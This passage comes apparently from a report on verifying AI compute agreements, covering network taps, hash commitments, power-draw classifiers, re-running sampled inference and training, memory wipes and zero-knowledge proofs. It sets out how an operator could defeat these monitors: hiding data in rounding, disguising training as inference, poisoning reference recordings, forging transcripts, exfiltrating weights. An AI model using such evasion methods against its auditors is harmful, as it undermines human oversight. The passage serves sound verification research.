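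Another defence is to let the device work without sending anything out. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) requires every function to work at a site with no network connection, or with a link that physically carries data only inwards. New rules and licences could arrive over such a link. This would rule out covert surveillance over the network, but it would not prevent coercion, because a chip that needs a licence will stop if none arrives.

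Dalrymple also requires that only publicly disclosed policies can block a computation. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the mechanism that disables a chip after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. These provisions rule out a secret off-switch but still allow a publicly disclosed one. Dalrymple wants rule changes to take effect within perhaps ten minutes so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. If chips also needed new permission that often, a dispute between governments could halt a data centre in minutes.

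The designers would therefore divide control among several parties, so that an update needs signatures from, say, three out of five and no government can impose a rule alone. But any three of the five could block a renewal by refusing to sign, which would stop the other two parties' chips as well as their own. If a treaty between the United States and China required both signatures, either government could shut down both countries' chips by refusing to sign.

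Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing a minimum set of permitted uses, at reduced speed, that nobody can revoke. Setting the guaranteed speed too high would leave the licence with little force, while setting it too low would make the guarantee of little use. The parties also could not fix a security flaw in that minimum version without the users' cooperation.

The people who hold the keys could still misuse any feature that can stop a chip. Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system of control over computing would have significant potential for abuse, and their main safeguard is requiring several major states to agree. That protects those states from one another more than it protects everyone else. A country that imports its chips and has no signature would depend on others for its computing. Within one country, a government could use licences against its critics, or large AI companies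 could lobby for terms that keep out competitors. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling for political reasons, however well it is engineered.

A device that only reports avoids most of these problems, because nobody can use it to switch anything off. Its owner still has to trust the manufacturer and accept that the reports reveal something about the computing work.

Open designs also do little about lost sales. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in August 2025, but they also wanted to support Chinese chipmakers, so it is hard to tell how many sales Nvidia lost over security concerns. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not assess commercial or sovereignty problems. A manufacturer that adds a meter or a licence on its own gives wary buyers a reason to buy elsewhere. A rule that applied equally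 to American and Chinese chips would remove that disadvantage, but it would need the kind of agreement that the devices are supposed to make possible.

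## Recording network traffic and power use outside the chips

An auditor who does not trust the operator's chips can install its own equipment around them. A network tap copies or hashes the data passing through a cable, and a sensor on a power line records the current the machines draw. Both can be added to existing data centres, and neither relies on a key held by a chip maker. Taps give more detailed evidence because they record what a cluster received and sent. Power sensors are less detailed, but they also cover work that sends nothing over a tapped cable.

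### How a hash fixes a record

The auditor wants a complete record of the traffic, but it contains customers' messages and other secrets that the operator will not hand over. A hash commitment solves this problem. The tap sends the auditor only a hash, a short code computed from each piece of traffic, and the operator keeps the data. If the auditor later asks about a piece, the operator must produce a file with the same hash.

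Suppose a model answers a customer with "hello". SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns this into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and the auditor stores the code. A year later, the operator claims the answer was "Hello", with a capital letter. The auditor hashes the claimed answer, gets a code that begins 185f8db3, and knows the record has changed.

To cheat, the operator would need two different messages with the same code. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, even if the operator could prepare both messages in advance. At 200 trillion attempts a second, the speed of a specialised Bitcoin-mining chip, the search would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ years.

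A tap would hash a fixed number of network packets together. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the model writes answers of 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The other 40 tokens go into the next hash. The operator must be able to rebuild the exact stream of packets for any hash the auditor picks, so it has to keep an index of which parts of each answer went into which hash. Grouping packets stops the auditor from identifying a very short message by hashing every likely word.

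The hash proves that the file is the one that passed the tap, but the auditor has to re-run a sample of the work to check whether the declared model produced it.

### The gateway design of April 2026

Cankaya and colleagues published their design on 28 April 2026. Its main component is a gateway through which all traffic between the cluster and the outside world must pass. The operator's front-end equipment decrypts incoming requests, and the gateway sits between that equipment and the internal network that leads to the chips. Answers leave by the same route. A large site would have many gateways running in parallel.

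The gateway cannot simply copy data, because an operator could hide messages in details that a hash of the content does not cover. For example, the sender can choose each connection's port number. Choosing 5001 instead of 5000 conveys one bit, and at 1,000 connections a second this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The design removes such choices in four steps.

1. The operator's device and the auditor's device each choose a random number and commit to it before either reveals its choice. The gateway combines the two numbers, so neither side can steer the result.
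2. The gateway overwrites port numbers and similar fields with these combined numbers.
3. It holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no information.
4. A processor hashes the content and sends the hashes to the auditor over a separate optical fibre.

Each side checks the other's equipment with optical splitters, fused glass fibres that divide a beam of light in two. Both sides can inspect the splitters, so neither has to trust the other's processors. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything on the auditor's fibre. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own data and confirms that nothing else is leaving the site. The operator also controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, and the auditor uses another splitter to confirm that the device did not alter the hashes themselves.

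Cankaya and colleagues calculated the data rate for 100,000 chips of the H100's generation, each serving customers at 2,000 tokens a second. Every token travels in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, so the site sends 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, a second. By their estimate, a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using an eighth of its circuits. The operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. Putting several tokens in each message would reduce these figures considerably.

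These are all calculations, because Cankaya and colleagues did not build a gateway. They ran a Python simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, about one eight-thousandth of the required rate. Much of the technology exists separately. Other researchers have built a switch that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange records its traffic with 60 tapping devices, according to Cankaya and colleagues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration, which specialists in network and physical security should then try to defeat.

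### What could still get past the gateway

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a hidden job out, but it does not prevent the job from running. Its value therefore depends on how much information can still get past it.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Repeated runs of a model can differ slightly because of rounding, so an auditor who re-runs a job has to tolerate small differences. An operator could choose among the tolerated answers to encode a message, at about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips at full output, that is 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, which takes up one terabyte at two bytes per weight, could leave the site in 2.3 days. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would close the leak, and DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial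 model. Faked breakdowns could leak only about a kilobit a day.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya guesses that strict rules on message formats and diagnostics could cut the hidden capacity of a 100,000-chip site to around 100 bits a second. Sending out the same model would then take about 2,500 years. Cankaya stresses that the guess needs testing against real traffic, and considers this the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough.

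Even 100 bits a second adds up to about a megabyte a day, as much text as two novels. That rate would be tolerable under a cap on training, where the forbidden product is an enormous file. A cap on research gets much less protection, because the valuable result of a month's experiments may be a few pages long.

The design also leaves traffic *into* the site largely unrestricted. Prompts, images and uploaded files can contain almost anything, so an operator could easily hide instructions in them.

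### Taps at the edge and between the chips

Taps further inside the network could record a hidden job while it runs. In a note on taps, Cankaya estimates what this would involve for a unit of 256 H100s, which costs about $12 million including its share of the building.

| Position of the taps | What crosses the cables | Traffic per unit | What the taps record | Cost as a share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
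| Edge of the site | Requests, answers, files, staff commands | Under 1 gigabit a second for inference | Everything | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Datasets, models being loaded or saved | About 3 terabits a second to allow for bursts | Hashes of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between chips | Intermediate results and weight updates | Capacity of 205 terabits a second | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

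The costs cover materials but not guards or other physical security. Cankaya had no data on the full mix of traffic at the edge of a real site, so allowed for 100 times the expected amount. The equipment still came to $885,000 for a site with 200,000 chips that cost $9.3 billion.

The links between chips can carry more than 250,000 times as much data as inference sends over the edge, which is too much to store in full. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link that leaves the unit and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic this way would cost about $25,000 per unit. The operator could not predict which transfers would be recorded, and a single block of weight updates is distinctive enough to compare with the declared job.

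A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the live signal by about 0.5 decibels, plus up to 0.3 for splices and imperfections. Data from Meta suggest that some links in a large site already work close to their limits, so Cankaya expects even this loss to cause measurably more failures, which can interrupt a training run. The diverted beam has a tenth of the original power. On today's 400-gigabit links, a good receiver might barely be able to read it, with a margin of between −0.3 and +2.7 decibels. Links that signal twice as fast would need amplifiers or more sensitive detectors, and the cheaper fibre common over short distances is mostly unsuitable for splitters. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating how well splitters work at these speeds.

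Much of the traffic between chips never enters a fibre, because racks such as the NVL72 join their chips with copper. A tap on copper has to read the electrical signal and send it on again, which would require help from the maker of the switches or signal repeaters and at least a year before production could start. Taps between Google's "pods" would also miss the traffic inside each pod. A pod can hold more than 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run could take place inside one.

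An operator that encrypts its internal traffic in the ordinary way can keep the keys and decrypt the records later. If confidential computing hides the keys even from the operator, the auditor would have only hashes of data that nobody can read. A site may therefore have to choose between confidential computing and taps on some of its links.

The limited supply of optical switches is another reason to start at the edge. Covering the world's stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents would take 58,600 switches, one per unit, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya suggests installing edge taps first, then storage taps over some months or a year, and taps between chips over several years.

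### Training spread over several sites

An operator could divide a training run between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange weight updates through their edge taps, and in ordinary training the volume alone would reveal the run. For the 500-billion-weight model, a full set of updates is one terabyte. With a step every ten seconds, each site would send 800 gigabits a second, two and a half times what 100,000 chips send to customers.

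Training methods that communicate less are harder to detect by traffic volume. With an exchange every 38 minutes, as in the decentralised run INTELLECT-1, average traffic falls to 3.5 gigabits a second, about 1% of the customer traffic. The operator would still have to produce the file behind any hash the auditor chose, and a file of weight updates does not look like answers to customers. If the operator hid the updates in the rounding of real answers, at 40 megabits a second, only about 39 exchanges would be possible in 90 days, compared with 3,400 at one every 38 minutes.

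These limits apply to a declared site even if its partner site is secret. The declared site could receive updates hidden in prompts, but it would have to send its own updates out to contribute to the shared model. Two secret sites could exchange any data without being tapped, so taps do not replace the search for undeclared chips.

The group of chips enclosed by the taps also has to suit the workload. According to Cankaya's system overview, a group of a few hundred chips is large enough for inference, because the model's internal traffic stays within the group. Training may require either a boundary around the whole cluster or the more difficult taps between groups.

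### Telling training from inference by power use

Network taps may miss work done inside a rack wired with copper, but that work still uses electricity, and training draws power in a recognisable pattern. The chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results or update the weights, and inference has no weight updates.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data.

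Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to mislead the sensor, as an operator might, by disguising training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had been given examples of only the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training in three cases, but only 48–88% when small updates to an add-on for the model were scattered among ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. They regard these four tests as a first look rather than a full trial against a determined opponent.

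An operator might disguise a workload in a way that no classifier has been trained to recognise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoids this problem by checking only whether the current matches the declared work. Its detector, trained only on recordings of inference and idle time on one H200, caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

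The weak point is the reference recording, which the auditor has to make on the operator's machine. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one type of disguised training, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recordings and regularly run some training to confirm that the alarm goes off. The tests included five disguises, but no operator adapted them to the detector. They also used a single small model, whereas a real site would have to record every kind of work it declares, which would be very hard for a research cluster.

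False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be more than 11,000 an hour. The true rate could be much lower or higher, because the estimate is based on a single event and less than half an hour of recorded inference.

A meter on the whole site's supply would need far less equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this approach in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detects training from the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips compute and communicate in step. When training was not disguised, the method detected at least 96% of it in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

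The simulated operator knew exactly how the detector worked and tried eight ways to defeat it. Only extreme variation in the work per training step had much success. The most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a small real experiment, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% more computing. If the penalty is the same at larger scales, disguising a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would increase it to nearly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

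These results come from simulated power data, and it is not yet known how well they carry over to a real site. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the pattern without slowing the training. Operators may install batteries anyway to protect the grid, in which case the auditor would have to put a meter between the chips and the batteries. The method also misses training in which the chips do not work in step, and it may flag some innocent jobs whose power use has a similar rhythm.

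Power readings are much worse at showing *how much* computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s and found a 25-fold range, depending on the number format and the data. An operator can therefore declare work that might use a lot of energy, run it in a way that uses less, and use the difference for undeclared work. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The researchers also constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy use and hid at least 41%.

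If the auditor can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the worst case falls to 5.9% of peak capacity. For 100,000 H100s over 90 days, that would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still more than the whole training run of the 500-billion-weight model. Power sensors are better suited to flagging undeclared training than to enforcing a cap by themselves.

### Why the wiring and the building come first

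All these methods depend on the auditor's equipment being on every relevant cable. A single unlisted fibre carrying 400 gigabits a second could take the one-terabyte model out of the building in 20 seconds, and a technician could carry out 28 copies on one 28-terabyte disk. Leaks through more exotic channels matter much less because they are so slow. Radio signals from memory chips, one of the fastest such methods that researchers have demonstrated, carry about 1,000 bits a second over three metres and would take about 250 years to send the model.

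The auditor therefore has to trace the cables from the chips to the taps before relying on any hash. Networks in a site may share switches, which can let the operator route data around a tap. Separate cabling for each network makes this easier to rule out, and several taps along one path can reveal traffic that took an unexpected route. The auditor has to check power sensors just as carefully, because a second supply line or a generator could feed chips that the meter does not cover. Even in Kimpson's laboratory test, the probe missed the current that reached the chip through its slot in the server.

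The wiring also has to stay as the auditor found it. Cankaya's system overview calls for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters, and the devices they handle. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sound. Both sides would inspect random samples of the splitters and other simple parts, and could swap them out to examine them in a laboratory.

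Cankaya lists how to install the taps securely, and even how to power them, among the open questions. But the auditor could start tracing cables and controlling the doors during the visits to count the chips.

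## Re-running a sample of the recorded work

The auditor checks how the operator produced the files the taps hashed by picking some of the committed records at random and having the work run again on separate equipment. If the declared model and data give the recorded result, the operator described that piece of work accurately. Re-computation is practical because a few hundred or a few thousand records can be enough, however many the site produces.

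### From a hash to a verdict

For a single request to a model, Cankaya's system overview sets out roughly these steps.

1. The auditor picks hashes at random. The operator could not have known which ones when the taps recorded the traffic.
2. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes, an index of what they contain and the technical details needed for a re-run. All of it goes into an isolated room at the site.
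3. Equipment in the room hashes the data, checks the result against the auditor's list and pieces together the request and the answer.
4. A powerful machine runs the declared model on the request. It never receives the recorded answer, so it cannot pass the test by copying it.
5. A much simpler device compares the two answers, and only the verdict leaves the room.

An operator fails outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data gives the wrong hash. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. It may mean that the operator lied about the model, but it could also result from a technical fault or a wrong software version in the index. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate such a mismatch.

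The auditor can also re-test old records with better software, as long as the operator has to keep the data. To go undetected, a faked record therefore has to pass future tests as well as present ones.

### Training transcripts and re-run segments

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed repeating only short segments of the run, and later schemes for checking training build on this idea.

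In Shavit's scheme, the operator keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. Firmware on each chip freezes the chip at random moments and hashes the part of the model in the chip's memory. Because the moments are random, the operator cannot swap in a harmless model just before a hash is taken. The auditor inspects a random sample of chips, collects the hashes and, for each one, asks the operator for the transcript of the run that produced it.

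To test a transcript, the auditor picks a checkpoint, trains from there on the recorded data until the next checkpoint, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. Small rounding differences build up during training, so the auditor accepts the segment if the distance between the two sets of weights, ‖W − W′‖, is below a tolerance ε.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed to repeat a segment but requires more storage. Suppose the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier examples took 100,000 steps and the operator saved 100 checkpoints. Repeating five segments would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 43 days on 1,000 H100s. With 1,000 checkpoints, repeating five segments would take just over four days, but the operator would have to store at least a petabyte.

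Shavit also calculated how many chips to inspect. For an operator with 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. At a threshold of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 would be enough. The calculation assumes that each chip saves a hash every ten days on average. It covers only runs that reach twice the threshold, because hashes from the permitted first half are not evidence of a violation. Shavit estimated that enforcing the lower threshold worldwide, with 10 million chips faster than the H100, would take about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

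Forgery remains an unsolved problem, because an operator might construct a false transcript that leads to the same weights but leaves out the forbidden data. Shavit took the segment test from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues designed to establish who trained a model. Other researchers have since published attacks that defeat that method. An operator under audit is a stronger opponent than a thief claiming someone else's model, since it has the true transcript to start from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

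Shavit suggests several defences against forgery. Every run could be required to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed, which would stop an operator from passing off a half-trained model as a fresh start. The operator could also commit to its data and settings before training begins, before it knows what weights will result. This does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during training. The auditor could also keep some of its tests secret. These defences do not prove that forgery is infeasible, and Shavit left finding such a proof to later research.

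Later designs get their evidence from different sources. Shavit relied on firmware that the chip maker would have to write and both sides would have to trust, whereas Cankaya relies mainly on taps outside the servers. Cankaya also wants every pass through a model recorded, in inference as well as training, and expects totals such as training FLOP to reveal too little about compliance with most rules.

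### Why the same input can give a different answer

To re-run inference, an auditor only has to send the same request to the same model, but the answer can differ from the recorded one even when the software always chooses the top-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model, run this way, gave 80 different answers to the same request over 1,000 attempts.

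Re-running the same work can give slightly different results because chips round numbers, which makes a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. A model adds up a huge number of values, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together). On a busy server, the batch size changes constantly.

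These differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when the top two have nearly equal scores. One run then produces "big" where another produces "large", and the two answers differ from that point on.

The auditor can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer into the model instead of generating a new one. At each position, the model calculates which token it would have chosen given the recorded text before it, so a near-tie at one position does not affect the comparison at later ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer, because the chip can process all the positions at once.

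### How DiFR separates noise from a changed model

Most AI services choose tokens partly at random. In the common method that Karvonen and colleagues study, the model gives each possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature determines how large the random numbers are. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same series from the same seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly.

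DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far the recorded token fell short in the auditor's calculation:

gap = (score + random number of the auditor's token) − (score + random number of the recorded token)

Suppose the auditor's totals are 7.31 for "large" and 7.30 for "big", and the operator's record has "big". Rounding easily explains this gap of 0.01, but it would rarely explain a gap of 3. If the token with the auditor's highest total matches the recorded one, the gap is zero, as it is for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. The auditor caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with that of runs known to be honest.

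Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sent each model 2,000 prompts and collected about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. The honest configurations differed in their chips, their software and how they split the model between chips. Each dishonest configuration changed one thing, such as compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4, which an operator might do to free chips for hidden work.

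The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The measure runs from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation) and covers only thresholds that would falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Undeclared change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
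| Cached intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The method missed the temperature change because the honest runs mixed two types of chip, and the noise between them was as large as the effect. When the auditor used the same type of chip, layout and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change too.

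The operator can make the test more sensitive by also recording a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal state. With fingerprints, four tokens were enough to separate the 4-bit model perfectly from the declared one. The fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated the text, so the token test is still needed.

Karvonen and colleagues tried one simple form of cheating, adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its answers passed a cruder statistical test. DiFR still detected the change. They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. They also did not test a model that had been secretly trained further, which is the change that matters most for a rule allowing only approved models.

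An innocent difference in setup can look like cheating. In a small survey, Karvonen and colleagues sent the same prompts to five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the three that diverged most from the reference were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor would have to rule out such causes before reporting a violation.

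### Recording enough detail for an exact match

Most of the noise is predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. The results were identical to the last bit whenever five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the weights, the way the model was split between chips, the software versions and the batch size. Different chips of the same type gave the same results, even at different cloud providers. Of these five, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

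The exception was software for certain compressed models, which lets parts of the chip add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in only a few cases.

The auditor does not need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. For one type of layer in a small model, the program matched every intermediate value on four types of chip. For the more complicated attention layer, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most frontier models. However, repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models on real chips did match exactly.

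An exact match prevents the operator from hiding messages in the rounding of answers, which was the largest leak in the gateway design. It also helps to reveal undeclared work. If the operator adds its own requests to a customer's batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding of the customer's answer. However, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and for inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens the batch size stopped affecting how the model processed them. Software that gives the same answer at any batch size, such as DeepSeek's, would hide the extra requests completely. Cankaya suggests that a rule could require software whose rounding depends on details such as batch size.

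Cankaya did not test training, where the calculations that update the weights more often add numbers in an unpredictable order. Frontier developers already tend to prefer repeatable methods, because these methods make training more stable. Until someone demonstrates exact re-runs of training at scale, the auditor will need a tolerance like Shavit's, and a forger can try to stay within it.

### How many records to re-run

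Suppose a share f of the committed records is false, and a re-run recognises a false record with probability q. A randomly chosen record then exposes the operator with probability fq and fails to do so with probability 1 − fq. If the auditor picks n records independently, all of them fail to expose the operator with probability (1 − fq)ⁿ, so the detection probability is

1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

With f = 1%, q = 1 and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, the same as for the sample of 300 servers in the chip count. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 re-runs are as informative at a site with a billion records as at one with a million. The chance of recognising a false record matters as much as the share of false records, as the next table shows for f = 1%.

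| Chance of recognising a false record (q) | Detection probability with 300 re-runs | Re-runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 300 |
| 50% | 78% | 600 |
| 10% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 30,000 |

DiFR's results suggest that q could be low for a single answer. The average answer in one large set of usage data was about 600 tokens long, too short to reveal 8-bit compression of the cache reliably. The auditor would have to pool many answers, which works if the operator compressed the cache for all of them but not if it did so for one in a hundred.

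The number of false alarms also grows with the sample. If each re-run of an honest record has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 300 re-runs of an honest operator's records will produce three false alarms on average, and at least one in 95% of audits. An operator with 1% of its records false would produce about six alarms in total. One audit could not reliably tell the two operators apart, so the auditor would have to repeat suspicious tests with more data or insist on exact matches.

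The auditor also has to decide what counts as one record. A training run may be a single entry among millions of short answers, so a sample that gave every entry the same chance would almost certainly miss it. Weighting each entry by its chip-hours solves this. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3% of the computing in 90 days. If the operator disguised the run under false records, 300 weighted re-runs would almost certainly include at least one of those records. Even if q were only 10%, the probability of detection would be 62%.

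Re-running answers takes little compute. Cankaya gives an example of re-running 3,200 conversations, averaging 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. This takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in under three hours. If 0.1% of an operator's records were false, the re-runs would have a 96% chance of catching it. Imitating the chips on ordinary processors would take roughly 30 processors running all day.

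### Work that never entered the records

In the formula, f is the share of false records among those the operator *committed*. If a tenth of the chips run a secret job that leaves no record, and the operator describes everything else honestly, f is zero. Every re-run would then match, so the detection probability is zero for any sample size.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that an operator who can match all the tapped traffic to declared work has shown that the cluster did nothing else. But the taps do not stop a hidden job from running, and its owner might take the result out of the cluster after the audit regime ends.

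Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, is meant to close this gap by showing that the verified entries in the operator's log leave too few chip-hours for a violation. A re-run can confirm that a job took place, but the auditor also has to know how long the job needed. Suppose an operator records that a training run kept 10,000 H100s busy for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. If its software actually reached 50%, the run took 72 days. The operator could have used the other 18 days for nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work, and every segment of the declared run would still pass a re-run.

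The auditor could time a segment on the same type of chip, but the operator has a reason to supply slow software for the test. If the auditor instead assumed the highest speed anyone has achieved, honest operators with ordinary software would look guilty. Requiring the re-run to match the recorded results exactly partly helps, because faster software often adds numbers in a different order and so rounds differently. An operator could also answer a popular request once and record it a thousand times. Every copy would pass the re-run, so the auditor should look for duplicates. Cankaya's overview proposes simulating how full each chip's memory was and how hard the chip was working, then comparing the simulation with the chip's recorded output. Other researchers are working on this but have not yet published their results.

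Memory wipes are another way to guard against long hidden training runs, which need somewhere to keep a half-trained model. The auditor periodically makes the operator overwrite all the memory in a group of machines. To do this, the auditor sends a key, from which the machines calculate random-looking numbers until their memory is full. The auditor then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

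samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports that Amodo Design has begun testing the method. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the company overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and an attached disk. From tests on H200 hardware, it estimates that the method would take 43 minutes on a server tray with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. The estimate assumes a time limit of one millisecond per answer. That is too short for cheating, which would take more than 65,000 steps of the calculation, because the processor could do only about 41,000 in that time. Including disks, which are much slower, could raise the total to over 24 hours.

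A weekly wipe would take up about 0.4% of an operator's computing time if it skipped the disks and 14% if it included them. A job hidden on 10,000 H100s would have to start again every week, so it could never exceed about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²⁵ over 90 days without wipes. Honest training runs would have to save their progress outside the wiped machines and reload it past a tap. That would be easier if data centres kept their disks apart from the servers, an arrangement that Amodo Design plans to investigate.

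All the connected machines have to be wiped at once, since the operator could otherwise move hidden data between them. Network switches also have memory, and nobody has worked out how to wipe it. Amodo Design expects under a gigabyte per machine to remain unwiped, to hold the software that runs the test. Across 12,500 servers, that could add up to about 13 terabytes, enough to hold a one-terabyte model split into pieces, so the auditor would also have to check what the unwiped memory contains.

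### Zero-knowledge proofs in place of a re-run

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. The operator could use one to prove that a committed model produced a committed answer, so the auditor's equipment would never handle the weights or the customer's text.

The proofs are slow to produce. In a system called zkLLM, proving one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100, which could do the underlying arithmetic in about half a second. Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for production, and cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each token. But an auditor who already has the recorded answer needs a proof of only one pass over the whole text, and only for a sample of answers.

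On that basis, Cankaya's overview calculates that the operator of a site with 200,000 chips serving a model of the same size could produce about 11,000 proofs a day by setting aside 100 chips, or 0.05% of the total. If no proof failed that day, an auditor could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of the answers were false. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, provided that the chip time per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in tests on models of up to 13 billion weights.

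Those figures are low enough to make sampling with proofs plausible, but they apply only to inference. The proofs also work with whole numbers and do not reproduce the chips' rounding, so a proved answer may differ slightly from the recorded one. The auditor would again need a tolerance, unless someone finds a way to build that rounding into the proof. Systems such as zkLLM also require the operator to publish the model's architecture, including the number and type of its layers, which frontier companies usually keep secret. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a fallback for now and would start with re-runs, even though these require bringing the operator's data into a room with equipment the auditor controls.

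## Keeping the operator's secrets from the auditor

To re-run a record, the auditor's equipment has to handle the operator's model weights and its customers' text. An operator has good reason to refuse, because the weights take months of computing to produce and fit on a single disk. The sampled records may also include military work, which matters if the auditor works for a rival state. But an auditor who sees too little can miss a violation. Ansari treats confidentiality and evidence of compliance as competing requirements. He cites Heim and colleagues, who judge that protected areas on chips cannot yet support detailed checks of a workload unless someone looks at the customer's code or data.

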